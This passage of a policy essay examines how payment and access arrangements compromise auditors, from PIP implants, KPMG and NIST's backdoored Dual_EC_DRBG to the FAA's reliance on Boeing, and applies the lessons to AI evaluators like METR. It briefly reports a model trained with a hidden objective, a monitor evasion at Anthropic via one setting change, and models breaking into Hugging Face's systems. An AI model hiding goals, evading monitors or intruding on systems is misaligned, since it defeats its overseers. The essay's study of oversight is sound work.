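Having investors pay for ratings again wouldn't remove every bias either. An investor who already owns a bond wants it to get a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position influenced participants' ratings, although less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

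### Breast implants

Critics of maker-paid certification often cite Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants. In the European Union, medical device makers choose and pay the private "notified bodies" that certify their products. PIP commissioned the German company TÜV Rheinland, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). TÜV certified the implants, but PIP was filling many of them with cheap industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants before the product left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

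TÜV examined the implants' design and visited the factory to review its quality system. It announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel beforehand. EU law let a notified body make surprise visits but did not generally require them, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). French regulators uncovered the fraud when they inspected the factory.

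Courts have disagreed about how much blame TÜV deserves. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* emphasizes that French criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud. German courts dismissed more than 240 claims against it. But according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a French court held that a suitably thorough inspection could have discovered the fraud.

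The PIP case is weaker evidence about the influence of money than its critics suggest, because nobody has shown that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its business. It is better evidence that certifiers have little incentive to look hard, since a certifier that checks more than the rules require can lose a client and gains nothing. EU law now requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit to manufacturers at least once every five years. The equivalent for an AI auditor would be testing the model that customers are using today instead of a copy that the developer prepared for the audit.

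### Inspecting the auditors

American public companies choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC supervises.

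Public companies, and later brokers, have funded the board through a compulsory levy. A company can't reduce its share by complaining about an inspector, so the levy is safer than a fee for each inspection. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine an audit firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

The best evidence that this improved audits comes from abroad. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the board, but for years some governments, including China's, would not let the board's inspectors in. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients seemed to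 manipulate earnings less. These differences did not exist before inspections began. In the United States, more than 600 small audit firms left the market between 2001 and 2008, and they seem to have been worse than the ones that stayed.

In its 2023 inspections, the board still found that the auditor had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates how common the problem is. Even so, two decades of inspections haven't made up for companies hiring their own auditors.

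The board's inspectors could also be compromised. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, did badly in the board's inspections and in 2015 hired one of the inspectors, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to examine. Former colleagues at the board, one of whom hoped for a job at KPMG, later supplied newer lists. KPMG staff reviewed the listed audits again before the inspectors arrived. The firm dismissed several partners in 2017 after learning of the scheme, and in 2019 paid $50 million to settle with the SEC over the scheme and over employees who had cheated on training exams.

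The levy did nothing to prevent this, because the temptation was a future salary. A compulsory fund for AI auditing would have the same gap, and AI developers pay much better than accounting firms. The 12-month hiring ban that California dropped from AB 1405 would help, as would letting very few people see the list of re-checks.

### When insurers pay

Fire insurers had a different reason to pay for tests, since they lost money when a faulty product burned down a building. In the 1890s electric lighting was spreading fast and causing fires. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, set up a small laboratory in Chicago in 1894 with insurers' backing, and it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Passing a faulty product would have cost the insurers money, so their interests were close to those of the public.

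Manufacturers gradually took over the cost and now pay UL to test their products. This is the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but UL's mark has kept a good reputation for more than a century. It has helped that insurers, city inspectors and large shops came to demand the mark and would stop if it became worthless. UL's inspectors also make unannounced visits to factories after certification. UL has thousands of customers, so it can afford to lose one that wants an easy pass.

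Manufacturers have still fooled UL. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, which made circuit breakers for millions of American homes, disclosed that the company had cheated on tests to get UL's approval for many of its breakers. UL's testing company sold shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024 and now has investors who expect profits, although a separate nonprofit writes the standards. Nobody has run a trial on UL like the one in Gujarat, so we know from its record that payment by manufacturers can work, but not how often it does.

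Insurers also fund an institute that crash-tests American cars, and some people hope they will do something similar for AI. They would probably be good at funding tests for ordinary losses, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. They are less suited to funding tests for catastrophes, because an insurance policy has a limit, and a disaster that did a hundred times that much damage would cost the insurer no more than one that just reached it. Insurers can also exclude the risks they fear most.

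### A common fund for AI audits

Several proposals would stop AI developers from choosing their own checkers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues, who offer the most detailed plan, want a law requiring companies to pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale.

One public body would decide which verifiers were qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the money in a fund, choose a verifier for each job and pay it as the work reached agreed stages. Verifiers would bid by submitting test plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A developer could object that a verifier had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but couldn't choose its own. Neither a favorable result nor a longer list of failures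 would earn the verifier more money. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could block.

This plan has most of what worked in Gujarat, including the re-checks. The main difference is that the administrator would use its judgment where Gujarat used a lottery. That makes some sense, because the Italian results suggest that expertise matters. But developers can lobby an administrator that has a choice. A good compromise would be to let the administrator decide which checkers are competent for a job and then choose among them by lottery.

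The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Industry fees would fund it, but companies could choose whether to join. Voluntary membership would be easier to get through Congress than a compulsory levy, but it would also let a developer stay out if it expected a bad result, or leave after getting one. FINRA is also funded by fees, but brokers can't opt out of it.

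If the scheme must be voluntary, the companies should at least make multiyear commitments, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. But the board needs periodic top-ups, so its members know they still depend on Meta for money.

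A checker can also take money from payers with different interests. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, and separate committees oversee the research and review the results. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. Both sides had helped pay for it, so neither could easily dismiss it. An AI fund that combined a levy with some public money might earn similar trust.

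### Five clients instead of 473

The trial in Gujarat had 473 plants and dozens of audit firms. There are only about five frontier developers, so some of the remedies that worked in Gujarat would be less effective for AI.

With so few clients, a verifier and a developer would soon get to know each other even under random assignment. If the administrator chose at random among three verifiers for each audit, a developer would have a one in three chance of getting the same verifier again at its next audit. The developer couldn't dismiss the verifier, but it could make the work unpleasant, complain to the administrator or offer the verifier's staff jobs. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning a client's business is expensive, as it surely is at a frontier lab. Longer assignments would save time but give the two sides longer to become friends.

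Re-checking AI evaluations would also be harder. In Gujarat the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same place with the same equipment, so a large disagreement usually meant somebody had cheated. Honest AI evaluators can disagree, so an accuracy bonus might reward a verifier for guessing what the re-checker would say. The administrator would need an agreed test method before it could pay for accuracy.

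An administrator could also plant a known fault and see whether the verifier finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version in which the person paying secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. An administrator could set verifiers similar tests before giving them real work. These tests would measure skill better than they measure honesty, since a verifier that recognized a test would behave well during it.

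One advantage of having few clients is that re-checking them is affordable. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and could never have re-measured them all. A fund could pay a second team to repeat part of every frontier audit, and the fee would be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A verifier that expected this every time would have little to gain from a false pass.

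But honest reports in Gujarat changed behavior mainly at the plants that had reason to fear the regulator, which could cut off a factory's power. The White House accord has no equivalent penalty. If auditors were paid in a better way, the public could learn more accurately how careful each developer is, but a careless developer could still carry on.

The companies could give up the choice of auditor without a new law. They have until 31 December to hire one, and they could agree on a list of competent firms, put several years' fees into a trust and let someone else draw names from the list.

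## Whether a public standards body can resist its own government

A levy and a lottery can protect a checker from the companies it checks, but not from the government that appoints its director. NIST is a good test case because it has already failed once to withstand government pressure. In 2006 it published a cryptographic standard that the NSA had very probably sabotaged, and many cryptographers stopped trusting NIST when this came out in 2013. Yet by late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used an encryption method that NIST had standardized in 2024.

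### Two points on a curve

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so computers need random numbers to generate them. Most software uses an algorithm to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. NIST's 2006 standard offered four such algorithms. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, by the NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2015), says that NIST supplied two of them and the NSA supplied the other two, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

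Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Adding P to itself s times gives another point, written sP. There is no publicly known practical way for an ordinary computer to recover s from sP. The generator holds a secret number s. It calculates sQ and releases most of that point's first coordinate as its random output. It then calculates sP, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number.

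Whoever picked the points could have started with Q, chosen a number d and set P equal to dQ, and the two points would look ordinary to everyone else. Someone who knows d and sees one block of output can try all 65,536 possible values of the part missing from it to find sQ. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number. From then on, that person can predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys.

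Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed this at a conference in August 2007, using a point they had chosen themselves. They needed about 32 bytes of output. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing d for the official points, and they had no way to check whether it did.

NIST's outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), later found that cryptographers had warned NIST about the danger while the standard was still a draft (*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, 2014). NIST responded by adding an optional way for users to generate their own points. But products had to include the original points to get NIST's validation, and Kelsey writes that nobody seems ever to have used the option. NIST kept the algorithm because the Defense Department was already using it and NIST thought a backdoor was unlikely. NIST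 later told the reviewers that it should have asked whether to standardize any algorithm that could contain a backdoor. That question would have been easier because nobody would have had to guess the NSA's motives.

In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The documents described an NSA program, costing about $250 million a year, whose aims included influencing commercial encryption standards. According to the Times, internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had standardized. Nobody has published d, the secret number that would let its holder predict the generator's output, so the proof is incomplete, but few cryptographers now doubt that the NSA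 engineered the weakness.

Within days, NIST told everyone to stop using the algorithm, and in 2015 it removed the algorithm from the standard. By then more than 50 validated products had included it. A weakness that one government wants for its own use can also help its rivals. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, had used the algorithm with a different Q. In 2015 researchers found that intruders had replaced that Q with another in 2012, presumably to read customers' traffic.

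### What the review found

VCAT recruited seven experts, including Vint Cerf of Google, Ron Rivest of MIT and the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, and NIST published all seven reports. Their review didn't cover the NSA's own procedures, so they could explain how NIST had come to adopt the algorithm but not what the NSA had intended.

The main explanation was that NIST had too few experts on elliptic curves and relied on the NSA's. Kelsey adds that the drafting committee dismissed outside criticism and that a committee member championed the algorithm. NIST had also kept such poor records that it struggled to reconstruct what had happened.

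One of the seven, Edward Felten of Princeton, pointed out that the NSA has also improved NIST's standards. In the 1970s it helped strengthen the Data Encryption Standard but kept its reasons secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had helped or sabotaged the cipher, and critics suspected a backdoor for years. Around 1990, academics worked out that the NSA's change had protected the cipher against an attack they hadn't known about.

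NIST promised to name NSA employees who co-write its standards, to require public analysis of any algorithm the NSA proposes, and to publish comments on drafts along with its answers. It also planned to hire more cryptographers. VCAT told NIST that it must be able to reject the NSA's advice, but Congress still required NIST to ask for it. Kelsey thought the new procedures were mostly "not enough" to stop another such attack, and put more hope in independent expertise and a change of culture.

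The NSA has a similar conflict of interest in AI. Its director sets the secret threshold for vetting models, and the agency, which breaks into foreign networks, has obvious uses for a model that hacks well.

### Competitions that anyone could enter

NIST had run a more trustworthy process before 2006. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard, and it accepted 15 designs from teams in about a dozen countries. The teams published their designs and attacked one another's. Deutsche Telekom's entry was broken at the same conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over three American finalists, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

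NIST produced both AES and Dual_EC_DRBG within about five years, under the same legal duty to consult the NSA. The biggest difference was that NIST chose AES through a competition. The NSA could have entered a design with a backdoor, but rival teams would have had good reason to look for it, and NIST could have picked another design.

After the scandal, NIST ran another competition, for "post-quantum" methods that should resist attacks by future quantum computers. It received 82 submissions by the 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six public conferences between 2018 and 2025. In *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026), Dustin Moody, who leads this work, says that every round eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. In 2022 a researcher broke the finalist Rainbow over a weekend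 on a laptop, and two Belgian academics broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. A mostly European team designed one of them, ML-KEM, which Cloudflare's traffic uses.

AI is now making the attacks stronger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a further signature standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's medium-sized version from 2^150 to 2^108 operations. That is about four trillion times less work, but still far too much for a real attack. The newsletter qtonicquantum reported that HAWK's designers, who had had the details since June, withdrew it about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers could check the mathematics themselves,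 so they didn't need to trust Anthropic.

Some people still distrust NIST. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued in 2022 for records of the NSA's part in the post-quantum competition, and China began searching for its own standards in 2025. Many browsers that use ML-KEM combine it with an older method that Bernstein designed, so an attacker would have to break both.

### The lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on lattices, and they use ones with a repeating structure to save computation. The new quantum attack exploits this structure. *S-unit attacks* (Ladd, 2021) shows that, since at least 2021, researchers had been debating on NIST's public forum how an attacker might exploit such structure.

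Anthropic had shared the results with several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. As rumors spread that AI had broken encryption, researchers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). The group's 21 members come from universities and companies in several countries and serve in a personal capacity. They published their verdict on the same day as the papers.

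The number of operations the attack needs grows more slowly with a parameter called n than it does for earlier attacks, but NIST's standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by raising a different parameter. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It advised people to keep moving to the new standards and urged NIST to standardize methods based on more varied mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

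NIST responded on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its standards and told organizations to move to them faster (NIST, 2026). NIST had an interest in defending the standards after working on them for almost a decade. But readers didn't have to rely on NIST's word, because CIRG had already published its own reasoning, and the security firm Trail of Bits had separately concluded that the results didn't break lattice cryptography (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). CIRG isn't perfectly neutral either, since one of its members helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anyone who suspects bias can read the papers, whose proofs have been checked by computer.

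In the same week, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed other findings, which affect some cryptography now in use. These findings remain secret. The cybersecurity agency CISA sees no "immediate and widespread threat". Google announced, without explaining why, that from March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use the elliptic curve P-256, Johnson reported. The NSA generated that curve in the 1990s, and NIST told VCAT's experts that it could not say how many starting values the NSA had tried. These facts may be unconnected, but without publication outsiders can't tell, so they have to trust the agencies and the companies.

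### What AI testers can copy

NIST recovered largely because people could use its standards without trusting the agency. Anyone could check the published designs and the published attacks on them, and foreigners took part as designers and critics. Anyone hiding a weakness would have had to get it past hundreds of experts who didn't work for the US government.

AI safety testing mostly lacks these protections. A cryptographer in Singapore can download AES and attack it, but can't do the same with an unreleased model from OpenAI or a classified test for biological weapons. Experts can honestly disagree about AI test scores in a way they can't about a mathematical proof that a cipher is broken. AI testing also has less time, since a frontier model may be out of date in months, while the AES competition took almost four years and its winner has lasted for 25.

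Standards for handling models are easier to open to outsiders than the models themselves. NIST could invite teams from any country to design a sealed environment for testing AI agents, publish the designs, and let rival teams try to break out using open-weight models such as GLM-5.3. Chinese researchers could take part without seeing any American secrets. The winning design might fail to contain a stronger unreleased model, but the contest would still be a much better basis for a standard than a private agreement between an agency and three companies.

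An institute could also make its secret tests somewhat easier to check by publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions and scoring rules before a test, then releasing the harmless questions once it retired them. Anyone could then confirm that the institute hadn't changed the test after seeing who failed. But only reviewers with security clearances, ideally from more than one country, could check the questions that are too dangerous ever to release.

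### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

An institute that has to keep secrets needs other protection, usually a law that stops politicians from dismissing its head. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect them. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The Court reasoned that an agency that enforces a law against private parties is using the president's power, so the president must be able to remove the people who run it.

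Gadinis reads the ruling to mean that only the Federal Reserve escapes White House control, which goes a little further than the Court did. The Court did not decide what happens to offices that have no executive power. It cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions.

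The president cannot fire the head of the Government Accountability Office, the congressional agency that audits federal programs. The head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only through Congress. In 1986, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give executive duties to an official it can remove. A standards body with the same structure might therefore be able to test models and publish voluntary standards, but it could not block releases, fine developers or license verifiers.

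American law therefore makes Congress choose between protecting an institute's head and giving the institute power over companies. Lacking that power matters less for a standards body, because others can enforce its standards. But the bills that would establish the center in law would keep it in the Commerce Department, which is part of the executive branch. Moving it to Congress would instead expose it to pressure from party leaders, and might make it harder for its staff to work with the agencies that hold classified information.

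Congress might still be able to limit the dismissal of a director appointed by a cabinet secretary, such as the one the White House removed from the center after four days. The Supreme Court has twice upheld such limits for certain lower-ranking officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). *Slaughter* left unsettled whether those officers can still be protected, and *A President Unbound*, a critical essay from the California Law Review, argues that the decision effectively overruled other precedents. Anyone drafting a bill would be unwise to rely on this protection.

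The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 on the same day. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the Court relied on the independence of America's first central banks, which date from 1791 and 1816. An AI institute founded in 2023 has no similar history.

### Boards and separate budgets

Congress can still decide how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of board members to be present, or a supermajority vote, so that one party can't act alone. It warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

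Needing a quorum to publish would be a serious drawback for an AI institute that exists to publish findings, because a president could silence it by firing members. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance by the intelligence agencies. That left one member, too few for the board to start new investigations. A safer rule would be to publish each report on a set date unless a supermajority voted to withhold it.

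A separate budget protects an agency only if the person who controls it wants to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from Congress's yearly spending bills. In February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. NIST has no such separate budget. One of its officials told CyberScoop that its testing of cryptographic products had progressed "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that the queue would be in better shape if those people had stayed.

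Britain's Parliament could give UK AISI stronger protection by putting it under an independent board that reports to Parliament, as it did with official statistics in 2007. In 2017 the statistics board's chair publicly rebuked the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, for misusing a figure about payments to the EU. Independence doesn't guarantee good work, though. In 2023 the statistics office had to suspend its main employment estimates because too few people were answering its survey.

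### The labor statistics chief

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump called the figures rigged, without offering evidence, and fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. She had served about a year and a half of her term. The term did not protect her, because the law sets it at four years "unless sooner removed".

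The bureau kept publishing bad news. Its next report, on 5 September, showed weak hiring in August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000 jobs, the first monthly decline since 2020. The president's first choice as a replacement, E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, had suggested suspending the monthly report, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

The bureau's procedures seem to have protected its numbers better than the law protected its commissioner. Career staff calculate the numbers by a published method, and the commissioner sees them only when they are nearly final. The bureau announces release dates far in advance, so people would notice a missing report. Once a year it also corrects its survey against tax records that almost every employer files, which would expose a faked figure. But a new commissioner could change the methods gradually.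 Paul, Weiss also notes that *Slaughter* left open whether it will affect civil service protections. The bureau depends on yearly funding too, and it never collected the October household survey because of that autumn's government shutdown.

The bureau keeps individual employers' answers confidential while publishing its methods and totals, and an AI institute could do much the same with dangerous test questions. Since models don't arrive monthly, Congress could require a public summary within, say, 30 days of each frontier model's release. Under that rule, the center's pause on public reports in June would have been illegal, and someone could have sued. The center's results can't be checked against anything like tax records. The closest substitute is to have a second laboratory test the same model, and UK AISI already tests many of the same American models.

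## Whether a standards body can know enough without depending on AI companies

NIST adopted the NSA's weak random number generator partly because it had too few experts of its own and relied on the NSA's. An AI safety standards body could come to rely on AI developers in the same way. The developers have the unreleased models and the logs of what those models did in training. Fortune (2026) noted that most frontier safety expertise is also inside these companies.

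A standards body that keeps its distance from AI companies will struggle to write a demanding standard, because it won't know what the best developers do or where their safeguards fail. If its staff work alongside the developers' staff, they will learn much more but may come to share the developers' views. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, went further and let manufacturers' employees do much of its checking.

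### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

For decades, the FAA has let manufacturers' own engineers check parts of a design against FAA rules and approve them on the agency's behalf. The FAA chose these engineers at Boeing and supervised them directly until 2009, when it let Boeing choose and manage them instead. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually worked in the program, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people.

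The FAA had practical reasons to delegate. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also knew the company's newest systems better than the government's engineers did. Congress wanted faster approvals, and in October 2018, about three weeks before the first crash, it passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more.

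The plane was the 737 MAX, which Boeing had launched in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far as first planned. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't know about this change. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By late 2016 it had also handed Boeing 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans.

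In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure in 2012, and that Boeing had judged that such a slow response could be catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew this but did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists to suit Boeing, so working for the government did not guarantee independence either.

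The FAA had the legal power to demand any document about MCAS, but it had too few people who understood the system well enough to ask for the right ones.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each Boeing employee who works on the agency's behalf and assign them an FAA adviser. It must also check the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating their certification. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and may not interfere with employees doing the FAA's work.

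The record since then is mixed. In 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. In January of that year, a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts, and accident investigators faulted both Boeing and the FAA's inspections. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for several violations. In one, an employee had pressed a colleague working on the FAA's behalf to approve a plane that the colleague thought did not meet the standards. The same month, the FAA restored part of Boeing's authority to certify finished planes, which suggests that the agency still can't manage without the company.

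### What outside evaluators get to see

AI evaluators usually start with less access than the FAA had. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that most external tests have accessed the model from outside the company. Such a test can show that a model can hack, but not whether its developer would notice it hacking on the company's own network.

UK AISI gets more than that from some companies. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had given the institute versions of its systems with some safeguards switched off and let it read the reasoning of the software that monitors for misuse. But each company decides what to offer and when. Google told Time magazine that it gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported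 worries that some developers were building cozy relationships with their testers.

A government can also influence the terms of these testing agreements. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that when the American center announced new agreements in May 2026, it said OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan.

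Evaluators often have little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation may speed up existing tests, but it doesn't help much with finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

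Companies usually review evaluators' results before publication. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded an arrangement that let evaluators publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy. Such a review can catch mistakes and protect secrets, but it also gives the company a chance to dispute the conclusions.

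The evaluator METR has published its terms with AI companies in unusual detail, and they have improved. In August 2025 it disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. A few months later, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared their most capable internal models and could not veto the public report. The table compares the pilot with two later pieces of work at Anthropic.

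| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Internal models with their raw reasoning; private information about how the companies used and monitored AI | Redact its own information; leave without METR saying so |
| Review of Anthropic's account of misalignment risks, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact the review; it did neither |
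| Study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, August to October | Internal data, and about 15 interviews with staff | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic's comments on their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

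METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) admits that the evaluators' need for good relationships with the companies affected some of their decisions. For that reason, they offered the silent exit and objected to redactions only when the case for objecting was fairly strong. They sometimes dropped an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor central to their assessment, and they tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices are understandable in a pilot that any company could leave, but a standards body has to compare companies to find out whose practice is best.

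### Evaluators inside the company

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator needs access to a company's internal systems, because an outsider who could only query the model would probably have missed the flaw.

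Outside investigators can visit a company and still have limited access. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect data from the relevant infrastructure. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

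In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

The comparison with bank supervisors gives reason for concern. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed the problems behind the financial crisis. Beim found them too deferential to the banks, and one person told him that they had seen capture set in within three weeks. The supervisors had public salaries and legal powers, while METR has no legal powers.

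On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The work includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

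Accenture has a conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic also pays for the evaluations directly. A report critical of Anthropic could therefore hurt Accenture both as a contractor and as a firm that has built part of its business on Claude.

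METR is in a better position. It says that it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but that it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasized that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasized that the company could still require redactions. METR's next publication showed that both were right.

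METR had been studying since August how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 5 November, METR concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

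Anthropic's reason is good even on safety grounds, since publishing a faster way to build dangerous models would help nobody. But readers still can't check METR's reasoning, so they have to decide how much to trust METR.

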